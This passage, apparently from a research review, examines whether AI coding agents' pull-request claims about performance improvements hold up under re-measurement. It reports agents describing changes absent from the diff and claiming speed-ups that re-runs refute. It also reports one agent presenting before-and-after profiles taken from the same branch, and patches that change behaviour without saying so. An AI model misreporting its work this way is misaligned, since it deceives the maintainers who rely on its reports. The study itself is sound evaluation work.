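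Five judges compared the explanations written by the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with a record of what the passes it chose had done. Each judge marked each explanation "Correct" or "Incorrect". The table shows the share of explanations each judge accepted, both averaged over seven sets of programs and for one of those sets, which contains 32 programs from the OpenCV image-processing library.

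| Judge | Average over seven sets | OpenCV programs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.0% | 18 of 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.9% | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 96.5% | 31 of 32 |
| GPT-5 chat | 97.1% | 31 of 32 |
| Kimi K2 | 99.8% | 32 of 32 |

The mean is about 91%, but the judges disagreed too much for it to be very informative. On the OpenCV programs, Kimi K2 accepted all 14 explanations that DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected. Pan and colleagues regard the strictest judge's average of nearly 80% as a strong lower bound. That average gives a set of 11 programs the same weight as a set of 121, and counting every program equally lowers it to about 73%. It is also a lower bound on the share of true explanations only if the judge never accepts a false one. Agreement between judges doesn't rule out false acceptances, since Li and colleagues' jury unanimously accepted a wrong account of a security flaw.

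The judges' instructions made some errors easy to miss. Pan and colleagues told them not to analyse numerical predictions or "implementation minutiae". But when a model predicts that a pass will remove ten load instructions, the number is the easiest part to refute. In a sample log that Pan and colleagues print, two different passes are given the same full name, which is correct for only one of them. The log also contains a justification for a pass that optimises a certain kind of function call, along with a remark that the program shows no obvious case of it. A judge looking for general consistency could accept both.

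Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also judging a model trained on Claude's own explanations. The performance record contained cycle counts that a tool had estimated from the machine code, not timed runs. The experiment is therefore a loose test of the mechanism claim. It shows that many explanations roughly matched what the compiler did, but it doesn't establish what made the programs faster on a real processor, or by how much.

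### Explanations built from profiler data

A profiler records where a running program spends its time or other resources. An agent that sees the profiler's output doesn't have to guess the bottleneck from the code. *OPAL* (Zaeed, Islam and Inđić, 2025) gave GPT-4o the code of GPU kernels (functions that run on a GPU) and summaries of up to three kinds of profiling data. The prompt required the model to justify every edit with a specific finding in the data and to list the ideas it had considered but not applied. When the model was given only the code, it offered no optimisations.

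For two kernels, they profiled the code again after the change to see whether the bottleneck had eased. In the first, called Accuracy, the GPU was often waiting for memory. GPT-4o added the keyword `__restrict__` to two pointers. This lets the compiler assume that the pointers don't refer to overlapping memory, so it can reorder memory accesses. Afterwards the GPU issued an instruction every 3.5 cycles instead of every 6.4, and recorded stalls on one line fell from 45,387 to 22,642. The run time fell by 43–46% on every input tested. This is good evidence for the mechanism claim, because the patch made only one kind of change and the bottleneck it targeted eased.

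The evidence for the second kernel, Sobol, is harder to interpret. GPT-4o reduced the computation needed for a number conversion and also changed how many threads run together. A profile of the combined patch can't show how much each change contributed. The reduction in run time ranged from 4.6% to 87.6% depending on the input, so a speed claim would have meant little without specifying the workload.

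Some of the other reasons look doubtful. For a kernel called Shmembench, Zaeed and colleagues list the removal of a comment among the optimisations, with fewer stalls as the reason. Compilers ignore comments, so if the entry is accurate, this edit had no effect on speed. The kernel did get much faster, so a false reason can go unnoticed when the patch works. For another program, XSBench, the list includes a switch from double to single precision. This makes arithmetic faster but less exact, so the claim that the patch is correct should mention it.

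Zaeed and colleagues also propose "belief tracing", a method meant to reveal the model's reasoning. It scores each output word using P, the probability the model gave it. That probability measures how predictable the word was, but doesn't show what led the model to make the edit. With the constant they chose, the printed formula is exp(−2 log P), or 1/P², so less likely words get higher scores, the opposite of what they describe.

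*KEET* (Davis, Rydzy and colleagues, 2026) uses several model roles to write a full report on a GPU kernel. One role proposes hypotheses from the source code alone. Others analyse the profile, and a final reviewer marks each hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. This is a sensible way to handle claims about mechanism because it separates a model's guesses from what the measurements support. But the reviewer is also a model, and it checks the hypotheses against other models' analysis.

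To evaluate the reports, Davis and colleagues gave them to another model, gpt-oss-120b. It correctly answered 82% of hand-written multiple-choice questions about the kernels with a KEET report, compared with 79% with the code and raw profile figures. It also tried to speed up 11 kernels, making 20 attempts with each report. For five kernels, the largest speed-up came from a KEET report, and for three more it came from a version that also used a conventional analysis tool.

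These tests measure whether a report is useful, but as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a useful explanation need not be faithful. For a kernel from a program that solves linear equations, the KEET report attributed poor performance to slow memory accesses and thread groups that were too small. It also noted that the kernel used only 1.77% of the available memory throughput, which is evidence against a bandwidth limit. gpt-oss-120b then made the kernel 14.0 times faster by using larger groups and rearranging the data in memory, among other changes. The speedup is consistent with the report, but the best attempt without KEET made the kernel 12.4 times faster with similar changes. The result can't show which of the report's points were right, or whether the model needed the explanation.

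### What has not been tested

Describing a visible diff is easier for models than identifying the cause of a performance gain. Qwen-Max-0125 was given the whole change, and its summaries were right 93% of the time. Bolet and colleagues' models had to infer how a program would behave on particular hardware, and the best scored 64% on a question with two possible answers. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the models and tasks differ. But the gap makes sense, since a diff shows the whole change but often lacks the information needed to explain the gain. Profiling can supply some of that information, as it did for the Accuracy kernel.

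A direct test would give a model a patch with several edits, ask which one made the program faster, and compare its answer with timed runs that leave out each edit in turn. Pan and colleagues came closest by removing passes one by one, but they used estimated cycles and did not ask the judges to name the pass that mattered most. Without such a test, nobody can say how often a coding agent's mechanism claim is true. The process claim has been studied even less, because in these experiments the researchers ran and measured the code themselves, and the models had no tests or benchmarks of their own to report.

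## What agents write in support of their performance patches

In real pull requests (PRs), agents do make process claims, because they decide what to run and what to report. Several research teams have surveyed agents' PRs on GitHub. All of them either took their PRs from AIDev, a public dataset of PRs opened by coding agents, or reused its rules for recognising an agent's work. Their samples therefore overlap, so agreement between two surveys is weaker confirmation than it would be if the samples were independent.

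Peng and colleagues ran the largest survey of performance PRs, starting from 1.6 million PRs that people and agents opened in 2,807 projects between December 2024 and June 2026. They identified agent PRs by signs such as a known agent account. They then used title rules and a language model to pick out the PRs about performance. After filtering, 1,130 agent PRs remained, and they drew an equal number of human PRs from the same weeks.

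In a check against 100 hand-labelled PRs, about one in six of the PRs that the classifier marked as performance PRs were about something else. PRs count as "human" if they show no visible sign of a model, so some of their authors may have used one without disclosing it.

### How many PRs offer evidence

Three language models read each PR's title, description, comments, commit messages and diff, and voted on whether it contained evidence for its performance claim. By this count, 82.3% of agent PRs and 80.6% of human PRs contained evidence, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

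"Evidence" here includes benchmarks and profiles, but also static reasoning and remarks that the author tried the change locally. For the patch to `unique()`, the sentence about the scan growing with the square of the list's length would have counted as evidence. Among PRs that offered evidence, static reasoning was the main kind in 51.4% of those by agents and 39.3% of those by people. Benchmarks were the main kind in 46.1% of the agent PRs and 57.2% of the human ones. As a share of all performance PRs, those benchmark figures are about 37% for agents and 46% for people. Profiling bears most directly on the mechanism claim, but it was the main evidence in only about 2% of either group.

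During the study, agents caught up with humans in using benchmarks as their main evidence. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of agent PRs with evidence and 49.4% of human ones. A year later, the figures were 60.1% and 58.7%. The gap closed because the agents' share rose much more than the humans' share. The share of PRs with any evidence rose in both groups, from about 70% to more than 90%.

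People also seem to adjust their evidence to the change more than agents do. Some performance patches are mainly tidying, such as removing dead code or a duplicated calculation, and a reader can often tell from the diff that they save work. People offered evidence for 73.5% of these patches and 82.8% of other performance patches, while agents offered it for 83.0% and 81.7%. Among PRs with evidence, people gave a figure for 34.2% of tidying patches and 55.3% of the rest, compared with 45.5% and 51.7% for agents. One possible reason is that agents fill in a validation section whether or not the patch needs one. The extra evidence for simple patches does no harm, but it means a reviewer can infer little from the presence of such a section about how risky the agent thought the change was.

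### Why an earlier study found a larger gap

An earlier pilot by the same group, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), compared 324 agent PRs with 83 human ones and found agents well behind humans.

| | Pilot: agents | Pilot: people | Larger study: agents | Larger study: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any evidence | 45.7% | 63.6% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Mainly benchmarks | 25% | 49% | 46.1% | 57.2% |
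| Mainly static reasoning | 67.2% | 44.9% | 51.4% | 39.3% |

(The last two rows are shares of the PRs with evidence.)

Timing explains part of the difference, because the pilot's PRs end in August 2025, before most of the agents' improvement. But it can't explain all of it. In the first half of the larger study's period, which covers roughly the same months, 69.5% of agent PRs and 74.1% of human PRs offered evidence. Both rates are much higher than in the pilot, and the agents trail by about 5 points instead of 18.

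The samples also differ. Only 134 of the pilot's 324 agent PRs reappear in the larger study, and none of the pilot's 83 human PRs do. The pilot took agent PRs from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' marks of interest) but human PRs from projects with at least 500. Maintainers of better-known projects may ask contributors for more measurements, which would have raised the share of human PRs that included them. The larger study required at least 100 stars for both groups.

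The change in labelling may also matter. In the pilot, two models labelled each PR and people settled the disagreements. In the larger study, three models decided by majority vote, and nobody checked the accepted labels by hand. The models disagreed mostly over sentences about expected benefits, such as "this should reduce allocations", which can be read as the motive for a patch or as evidence that it works. When the pilot's two models disagreed about whether there was any evidence, one matched the human verdict 75.9% of the time and the other 32.8%. The trend within the larger study is therefore more trustworthy than the level in either study, because the same models labelled its early and late PRs.

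### Missing figures and missing costs

A PR can offer evidence without including numbers. To find PRs with figures, Peng and colleagues used a program that searched for a keyword such as "throughput" or "heap" together with an amount, such as 120 ms or "2.5x faster". It found at least one figure in 50.9% of the agent PRs with evidence and 52.4% of the human ones, or about 42% of all agent performance PRs and 43% of all human ones. Most of the PRs with figures gave only one kind, usually a running time.

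These counts are approximate. The program can't read screenshots or linked dashboards, and it found no figure in about a fifth of the PRs whose main evidence was a benchmark. It also produced false positives. Three models reviewed 88 of the PRs in which it had found a figure and rejected 11, often because the number described the test machine rather than a result.

A figure can also be for the wrong quantity. A patch that merges several database queries into one should reduce the number of queries, so a smaller program file would be weak evidence that it worked. For each type of optimisation, the researchers listed the quantities it should improve. Only 34.5% of the PRs with evidence gave a figure for at least one quantity on the list for their type of optimisation. Shuffling the lists among the types gave 23.7%, so the match is better than chance, but not by much.

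Figures for what a patch makes worse are even rarer. A cache stores results to avoid computing them again, so it normally uses more memory to save time. Peng and colleagues looked at 130 PRs that added caching or similar buffering and included a benchmark or profile. Of these, 96 reported a gain in time, throughput or data transfer, and 29 of the 96 also gave a memory figure. Memory use had improved in 12 of the 29. The other 17, or 17.7% of the 96, gave a figure for the extra memory they used. This share was equally low for agents and people.

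The other 79 authors didn't necessarily hide their patches' memory use. Some caches are tiny, and an author may mention the extra memory without giving an amount, which the program would not count. For example, the explanation of `unique()` includes the sentence "Each call needs extra memory for the set". But a maintainer with a memory limit can't do much with a disclosure that has no amount.

### Templates and tests

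A second survey, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), has a cleaner sample. Qi, Li and colleagues started with 71,677 agent PRs, dated up to October 2025, from projects with more than 100 stars. They used a text filter to select the 7,660 with phrases typical of performance problems and their fixes. Two language models then judged whether each PR's main change was meant to remove an inefficiency from the running product, and a third model broke ties. This left 1,613 PRs. Two of the researchers read each one independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 1,262 fixes by six agents in 582 projects.

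The last step removed 351 of the PRs that the models had accepted, more than a fifth. Most of these added features or reorganised code but mentioned performance in their descriptions. Peng and colleagues had no such step, so their sample probably contains more such PRs. However, their sample runs eight months later and has a matching group of human-written PRs.

Qi and colleagues hand-coded fixes that maintainers had accepted or rejected, and found that about 17% came with a measurement (a timing, a memory figure, a benchmark or profiler output). Peng and colleagues found a figure in a much larger share of agent PRs, 42%. Much of the gap is probably due to when the PRs were written. Benchmarks were the main evidence in a little over a fifth of all Peng and colleagues' agent PRs from the second quarter of 2025, which is close to 17%.

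About 31% of the fixes contained a numeric claim. At least 14% therefore gave a number without reporting a measurement. Some of these numbers may be counts the agent could read from the code, such as five queries reduced to one. Others may be estimates, and a reader can't tell whether "3x faster" was estimated or measured unless told.

The form of the text depends heavily on which agent wrote it. The median description by OpenAI's Codex has 39 words, and the median description by GitHub's Copilot has 393, with headings and bullet points. Qi and colleagues show one of each for two fixes that both cache a repeated computation. Length is thus a poor guide to how carefully an agent worked, but it does limit what the text can contain. The first three sentences about `unique()` take up 40 words and cover only the change and correctness claims.

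An agent can fit most of the five claims into a short description when it has something to report. Devin, for example, sped up a function in cal.com, a scheduling program. Its description states that it replaced an O(n²) nested loop with a faster lookup (change and mechanism), that it added a performance test with hundreds of date ranges (process), and that the time to handle that many ranges fell from about 6 seconds to about 70 ms, 85 times faster (speed, with a rough workload). The test is in the diff, so a reader can see what Devin measured.

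Agents changed at least one test file in 37% of the fixes, but only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or a benchmark. Most of the other changed tests checked that the program still gave the right results, or were updated only because the fix had renamed something. In one compiler project, for instance, Codex introduced faster instructions and updated six files of expected output with the new instruction names, but no test in the PR measured time. Of the 140 fixes with a performance test or benchmark, 66 used a workload of realistic size and 49 used a toy one. These figures don't show whether such tests would reveal a lost speed-up.

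An earlier study of 570 performance fixes written by people found test changes in 15% of them. The researchers chose the 13 projects those fixes came from, so the higher rate for agents may be due to differences between projects as much as differences between agents and people.

### Descriptions that do not match the diff

The surveys so far count what PRs contain. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the text with the code. They gave each of 23,247 agent PRs a score between 0 and 1:

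s = 0.3 · s_scope + 0.4 · s_files + 0.3 · s_task

The first part is high when the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The second is high when the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among those changed. The third is high when the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counts as a mismatch. If a description claims new tests and the diff contains none, s_files can fall to 0, which limits the score to 0.6 and gets the PR flagged. A PR that fails completely on only scope or only task can still score 0.7 and pass.

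The score flagged 406 PRs, or 1.7%. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, 0.9% for Claude Code, 0.8% for Codex and 0.4% for Devin. The Claude Code figure is based on only two flagged PRs out of 220.

Two of the researchers classified 432 PRs whose text did not fully match the code. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, it was a placeholder or boilerplate. Copilot accounts for much of the first type, which made up 74.0% of its mismatches. Many of these may be unfinished work rather than false reports. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs, markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), and phrases about starting to work on the problem, all of which an agent would leave behind if it opened a PR with a plan and then failed.

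The mix of types also depends on how the researchers found the PRs. They read 974, including 374 they picked because the score had flagged them. The score gives most weight to missing files, so claims of changes that the diff doesn't contain may be overrepresented among the 432.

The 1.7% mismatch rate is probably too low. Gong and colleagues tested the score on 600 PRs that two people had labelled. About three in four flagged PRs were real mismatches (precision 0.742), but the score missed almost half of the mismatches (recall 0.548). These rates imply that it flagged 31 PRs, 23 of them correctly, and missed 19 mismatches among the other 569. If it missed the same share of all the PRs it didn't flag, about 4.6% of the 23,247 would be mismatched. This estimate is rough because the researchers selected the 600 partly by score, and PRs near the threshold may be mismatched more often than most.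 They also defined mismatches strictly, counting partly matching descriptions as matching.

For performance patches, the larger problem is that the score doesn't measure speed or its causes. The survey's six types of task (features, bug fixes, documentation, tests, refactoring and chores) don't include performance, and adding it wouldn't fix this. If the good explanation of `unique()` said "the whole import from 10.0 s to 2.0 s" instead of "the whole import from 10.0 s to 6.8 s", its score would stay the same, because the length, the files and the task would not change. The false remark about the processor's cache would not lower the score either. But a true claim about the process could. For example, "I ran the test suite" mentions tests, while the patch changes no test file.

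Performance PRs sometimes describe changes that aren't there. When Qi and colleagues ran 23 rejected fixes, two lacked the change their descriptions announced, and one of these produced output byte-for-byte identical to the old version's. Counting exaggeration as well as missing changes turns up more mismatches. In another part of the study, Claude Opus read 80 agent descriptions of performance fixes alongside excerpts from the diffs and rated 21 as overclaiming. The judge is a model and the 80 fixes aren't a random sample, so this isn't a rate for all agent PRs. But it suggests that the 1.7% figure is low more because the score is narrow than because the descriptions are honest.

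Measures of textual similarity have the same weakness. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compares agents with people in two ways. The first measures how close each commit message (the note saved with each step of a change) is in meaning to one that a model wrote from the diff. Agents scored 0.72 and people 0.68. The second compares each PR description with the PR's own commit messages. Agents scored 0.86 and people 0.88. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single steps well but are worse at summarising a whole PR. They also warn that similarity may not capture whether a text is factually correct. The second comparison could hardly do so, because the same author usually wrote both texts, and a speed-up invented in both would count as a match.

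### What a reader can settle without running the code

A careful reader can catch mismatches that these scores miss, at least for the change claim. In wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio in the browser, Codex submitted a 19-line fix meant to store a sound's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The patch checks whether the stored data is still valid by comparing a new field with the current audio. But no line sets that field, so the program recomputes the frequencies each time it draws from decoded audio. The patch is small, changes a suitable file and fits its description in every respect that Gong and colleagues measured, so a reader has to follow the logic to notice that it doesn't work.

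Omissions are harder to find this way, because the reader has to think of an input the author didn't consider. Of 30 accepted fixes that Qi and colleagues ran on newly generated tests, 14 changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention.

Reading a PR that claims a speed-up mostly shows whether it includes evidence. In their pilot, Peng and colleagues found an agent PR with a claimed 7,400-fold speed-up and no benchmark code. That is a good reason to ask for the benchmark, but it doesn't prove the claim false, since the agent could have timed the function in a script it then deleted. A table of timings doesn't prove a claim true either, because models learn from human-written PRs, many of which contain such tables, and can produce a convincing one without measuring anything.

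Between 2025 and 2026, the share of agents' evidence that consisted mainly of benchmarks almost doubled. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine from their data whether agents started to measure more or became better at imitating the way people report measurements. To find out whether a patch is as fast as its description claims, someone has to build the code with and without the patch and time both versions.

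## What happens when the claimed speed-ups are run again

Researchers have only recently begun to re-run agents' PRs by building base and head and measuring both. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025), which sorted agents' performance PRs by topic, still described the evidence that these PRs bring measurable gains as "currently limited". Two groups have since re-run real PRs. Qi and colleagues re-ran 53 of the fixes from their survey in two experiments with different rules. Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Below the Stopwatch*, re-ran 82 PRs and also looked for signs of the cause stated in each one.

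### Rejected fixes that reported a measurement

For their first experiment, Qi and colleagues randomly selected 30 PRs that reported a measurement and were closed without being merged. Seven would not run in their set-up because they needed a live database or a very large Rust build. For each of the other 23, a Claude Opus agent built both versions in a container. The agent could see the PR and its claimed numbers, but not that the project had rejected the fix. It ran the workload named in the PR or, if there was none, a benchmark or test from the patch. In 16 of the 23 cases, it had to write a small workload itself. It ran each version three times, and the researchers compared the medians.

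Let r_c be the claimed speed-up ratio and r_m the measured one. A claim counted as reproduced if

r_m − 1 ≥ ½ · (r_c − 1).

To count as reproduced, a patch's measured gain had to be at least half the claimed gain. A claim of 3× is a gain of 2, so the patch needed a gain of 1, which is a 2× speed-up. At 1.5× the claim would be partly reproduced, and at 1× or below it would not be reproduced at all. A claim without a number needed a 1.2× speed-up. Under this rule, a large claim could fall far short and still pass. Devin's claim of an 85-fold speed-up in cal.com, which was not in this sample, would have passed at 43×.

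Of the 23 claimed speed-ups, 6 reproduced, 4 reproduced partly, and 13 did not. Of the 13 patches that failed, 6 ran slower than the base, 5 made no measurable difference, 1 crashed, and 1 lacked the change it described. The median speed ratio was 1.02, so the typical fix made almost no difference, though the middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.86 to 2.20. Sixteen PRs stated a specific gain, and the measured gain reached that figure in two of them.

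Some of the fixes that worked produced large gains. In kibo, a library of interface components, a chart redrew 37 times less often. In sift, memory allocations fell from 218 to 27 per operation. One fix was justified even without a careful benchmark, because it removed a loop that made 20,000 calls to the browser's history function within ten seconds of a page loading.

Across all 480 rejected fixes in the survey, 61% of the threads give no reason and only 3% include a request for a measurement, so the record doesn't support the conclusion that maintainers rejected these PRs because they saw through the claims. In one of the threads with such a request, Copilot had cached some lookups in a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim, and a reviewer asked what this would save "in real world terms". Without anyone timing the code, Copilot then conceded that the gains were much smaller than it had first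 described, and the PR closed four hours after it opened.

### Merged fixes, measured more carefully

The second experiment covers 30 merged fixes. Qi and colleagues picked them by judgement from 216 that changed a test file. They wanted code they could run repeatedly in isolation, without a network, database, graphics processor or user interface.

They ran each fix at three workload sizes. The smallest was the size used in the PR's own test, and the next was 10 to 100 times larger. The largest was the size in the PR's claim, or the largest at which the base still finished within a few seconds. At each size they ran each version 12 times, in the order base, head, head, base, so that a gradual change in the machine's speed would affect both about equally.

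A fix counted as delivering its speed-up if, at the largest size tested, the patched code took at least 5% less time than the original and the difference was statistically significant and not negligible. If the PR claimed a specific speed-up, the 95% confidence interval of the measured speed-up ratio also had to reach that number. By this standard, 18 of the 30 fixes delivered their speed-ups, 3 were faster but fell short of their claims, and 9 showed no significant gain or ran slower. The median speed-up ratio was 1.8.

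Only ten of the 30 PRs gave a figure for their speed-up. Four reached that figure, three fell short, and three showed no gain or a loss. One of those last three had claimed a 2.8× speed-up. Another, in a WhatsApp library written in Rust, had claimed 1.25× but allocated about 10% more memory than before.

For many fixes, the result depended on the size of the workload. Eight were slower than the base code at one of the three sizes, and five of the 18 that delivered a speed-up did so only at the larger sizes. In the Java library java-util, an agent replaced a scan through a map's keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. The new code was 9% slower with the four keys in the PR's own test but 4.8 times faster with 600 keys.

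### Why the two results cannot be compared

When rerun, 18 of 30 merged fixes delivered the claimed speed-up, and 6 of 23 rejected claims reproduced. Qi and colleagues do not conclude from this difference that maintainers merge the fixes that work, because the experiments differ in almost everything else besides whether the fixes were merged.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Random, from PRs with a reported measurement | By judgement, from PRs that changed a test and were easy to isolate |
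| Workload | One, usually written by the agent | Three sizes |
| Runs per version | 3 | 12 at each size |
| Standard when the PR gives a number | Half the claimed gain | The whole claimed ratio, within the confidence interval |
| Standard when it gives none | 1.2× | A significant reduction in cost of at least 5% |

The same patch could get a different verdict in each experiment. A PR that claims a 3× speed-up but has a measured ratio of 2.2×, with a narrow confidence interval, would be reproduced under the first rule but fall short under the second. A PR that gives no number and runs 1.1× faster would be only partly reproduced under the first rule but could deliver under the second. Neither rule is consistently stricter, so adjusting the totals can't correct for the difference. Two-thirds of the merged fixes gave no number, so for them "delivered" means only that the program got measurably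 faster.

### Which of the claims were false

Sorting the cases by which claim failed is more useful than giving each PR a single verdict, because a single verdict doesn't show what was wrong with the description.

Among the rejected fixes, the descriptions for softmaple and cosh claimed changes that the code didn't contain. Softmaple's description mentions a "chunking" step that isn't in the diff. Cosh's describes a reordering that isn't in the code, though the patched code still ran 1.95 times faster than the base. A reviewer who only timed the cosh patch would have accepted the whole description. The researchers counted the claim as not reproduced because something other than the described change made the code faster.

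False speed claims were the most common kind. In rsbuild, a tool for building web applications, an agent rewrote a function that removes redundant file paths from a list. The PR claimed a speed-up of 2–7×, but the new function was slower at 10, 200 and 1,000 paths, and at 1,000 it took two and a half times as long. In dragonfly, a PR that changed only constants claimed to cut processor use by 98%, but each cached query took nearly twice as long. The worst case was in opteryx, which runs database queries. Limiting the number of rows saves work if the engine applies the limit early. The patch moved the limit to after the projection, the step that produces the output columns, and a query on 1,000 rows became 80 times slower.

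Some claimed speed-ups did not appear because the patch did not work as described. The taiga-ui project has a component that displays a tree of items, and one patch was meant to create only the branches that a user had opened. When the agent ran the patched code, the component still created all 1,110 items and took 18% longer to draw them.

The clearest false process claim comes from a PR to an add-on for Blender, a 3D graphics program. The PR added a cache and presented profiles from before and after the change. The branch names show that both profiles came from the same branch of the code, so they compared the program with itself. The profiles may have been real profiler output, and a reader who saw only the figures would have had no reason to doubt them. In the re-run, the change made a benchmark with many simulated springs 57 times slower.

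Rerunning the code is otherwise a weak test of claims about what the author did. If a number doesn't recur, the author may have invented it or may have measured it on another machine or with other inputs. A second fix to the same Blender add-on crashed before its benchmark could finish, although its pull request reported a measurement. That is suspicious, but a crash can depend on the environment. Neither experiment established how often agents report runs that never happened.

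### Changes in behaviour that the descriptions leave out

In the first experiment, ten of the rejected fixes achieved their claimed improvements at least partly, but two of those ten broke something. One, in the remote terminal program vibetunnel, reduced the number of screen updates by 75% by waiting for a pause in the output before sending anything. This works well when output arrives in bursts, but a steady stream has no pauses, and the terminal's animation froze for four seconds. The other, in browser-use, was 1.19 times faster but found only 1,334 of the 2,000 clickable elements on a test page.

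For the merged fixes, Qi and colleagues searched for such changes systematically. They generated tests aimed at every line the patch had changed, repaired the tests until they compiled, and ran them on the code before and after the patch. They didn't need to know the correct output in advance, because they were only looking for inputs on which the two versions produced different results. They then judged whether each difference mattered.

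The versions behaved differently on at least one input in 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten of these, the difference was intended or had no consequence for callers. For example, one parser now reported an error where it used to hang. The other 14 had undisclosed changes in behaviour. Ten of those 14 failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function is supposed to handle and on which the base version had not failed.

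The binary search in java-util is one of them. Binary search works only if the keys are in ascending order. Suppose a map stores the keys 30, 20 and 10 in the order they were inserted. To find 10, the search checks the middle key, 20. Because 10 is smaller, it moves left, finds only 30, and reports that the key doesn't exist. The old scan would have found 10 in third place. Qi and colleagues found that the patched map does miss keys inserted in descending order, and the project later fixed this. The patch did make lookup much faster with many keys, as claimed, but it did not keep lookup correct.

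The numbagg case is harder to spot, because the two versions are equal on paper. Numbagg is a Python library for numerical work, and an agent changed how it calculates covariance, a measure of how two series of numbers vary together. There are two standard ways to write it:

(1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) = (1/n) · Σ xᵢyᵢ − x̄ȳ

The left side needs the averages x̄ and ȳ first, so the program has to read the data twice. A formula like the one on the right needs only one pass, but it can lose accuracy because computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose all the values are close to one million and the true covariance is 0.001. Both terms on the right are then about 10¹², and at that size neighbouring numbers in the usual double-precision format are about 0.00012 apart. Rounding each term once can shift it by 0.00006, so their difference can be off by 0.00012, or 12% of the correct answer.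 The left side avoids this because it subtracts the averages before multiplying, while the numbers are still small enough to be stored precisely. A reviewer who checked the algebra would have approved the change, but on data with a large offset from zero, the patched function's relative error grew to 0.13.

Other cases have more practical consequences. In a permissions library, a failed condition on a junior role could now cancel a permission that the role should have inherited. A rate limiter, meant to hold back clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active. The PRs' own tests include none of the inputs that exposed these changes. Where the researchers' reports describe the data used in a PR's benchmark, that data didn't trigger the problem either. In four of the 30 fixes, including the java-util one, the PR's own tests failed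 on the merged code.

### Looking for traces of the stated cause

In cosh and taiga-ui, the running code did not support the claimed mechanism. Sehgal and colleagues searched systematically for similar cases. They used a language model to extract the claimed mechanism from 1,343 performance PRs in which agents changed Python code. About 14% named no mechanism. For the rest, the researchers had listed in advance what each mechanism should change in the operating system or the processor. If a patch reads a file once instead of many times, the program should make fewer read requests to the operating system. If it removes a lock, the program should spend less time waiting for locks. If it uses a better algorithm, the program should need fewer instructions.

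Claude Code then built the code without the patch (the base) and with it (the head), and wrote a workload. Unlike the agent in Qi and colleagues' first experiment, it saw the code and the diff but not the PR's text, so the claim couldn't influence its choice of workload. The workload normally had to run at least 80% of the lines the patch changed. In a first batch of 150 PRs, 91 passed these checks, and the researchers analysed 82. They timed each version ten times and timed the base again as a control. A PR counted as faster if the median time fell by at least 5% and every run of the head beat every run of the base. A mechanism "held" if at least one of its expected signals changed by 10% or more in the right direction, again in every run.

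| | Faster | No clear change | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimed mechanism held | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| No trace of the claimed mechanism | 4 | 25 | 19 |

Only 32 of the 82 PRs made the code faster, and 22 made it slower. The stated mechanism held in 28 of the 32 faster PRs, but this test is easy to pass. For many mechanisms the expected signal is a lower instruction count, and almost anything that speeds up a program lowers it. Among the faster PRs, the count fell for 87.9% of the mechanisms they claimed and 76.7% of those they didn't. Operating system signals, such as file reads and waiting times, are more specific, appearing for 48.8% of claimed mechanisms and 28.7% of unclaimed ones. With only these signals, the mechanism held in 14 of the 28 PRs. The study therefore gives good evidence that many PRs don't have the effect they describe, but weaker evidence that the explanation is right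 when a PR succeeds.

In one of the four faster PRs without a trace, Copilot claimed to have made a photo manager, iPhotron, load pictures on demand instead of all at once. The new version took 2.28 seconds instead of 2.60, but it made 3.5 times as many requests to the operating system, read 2.5 times as much data and used a third more processor time. It also ran 32 threads instead of 19, so it may have finished sooner by doing more work in parallel, a gain that could disappear on a busier machine.

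In another PR, half of the claimed mechanism appeared, but the program got slower. According to Claude Code's description, a tool would no longer block while waiting for the network and would reuse its connections. The main thread did spend less time waiting, but the new version opened just as many connections as the old one and took 6.32 seconds instead of 4.32. A change to mlflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, worked as Copilot described. It transferred files in larger chunks. The number of read requests fell from 17,215 to 4,063 for the same amount of data, and the time fell by 18%.

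The workload's output also changed in 42 of the 82 PRs. Some of these changes are harmless, such as a new error message, so the figure isn't a count of bugs, but it fits with the 14 undisclosed changes among Qi and colleagues' merged fixes.

Of the 14 PRs that offered a benchmark, 8 made the code faster, compared with 12 of the 38 that offered only static reasoning. With so few PRs, chance could explain the gap, but if it held in a larger sample, reviewers could treat the presence of a benchmark as some evidence for the speed claim.

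### How much weight the re-runs can bear

All these samples are small. Even if the 23 rejected fixes were a random sample, the true share of reproducible claims could be anywhere from roughly one in ten to one in two. The merged fixes were not a random sample. Qi and colleagues suspect that their preference for small, self-contained changes made failure more likely, because the gain from such a change is easily lost when the compiler would have made the same improvement anyway. Sehgal and colleagues call their shares preliminary, and up to 15 of their 82 PRs come from a single project.

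The workloads are a bigger worry. For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, Claude Opus wrote the workload, and it may have chosen inputs the author didn't have in mind. A cache can't help if the workload never repeats a request. The agent in the other study couldn't see the claim, which protects against bias but makes it more likely to test the wrong part of a large patch. One of the slowdowns came from a second patch to iPhotron, which used thumbnails prepared in advance and ran 11 times slower on a workload with 500 unrelated files in the thumbnail folder. That is a real weakness in the patch, but most users' folders may not look like that. Specifying the workload in the PR would remove most of this uncertainty.

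Neither group re-ran PRs written by people, so the re-runs show that many of the agents' claims are false, but not that agents' claims are false more often than people's. Human-written optimisations can also fail. Qi and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Selakovic and Pradel, which found that 16% of 98 JavaScript optimisations made the program slower on at least one JavaScript engine.

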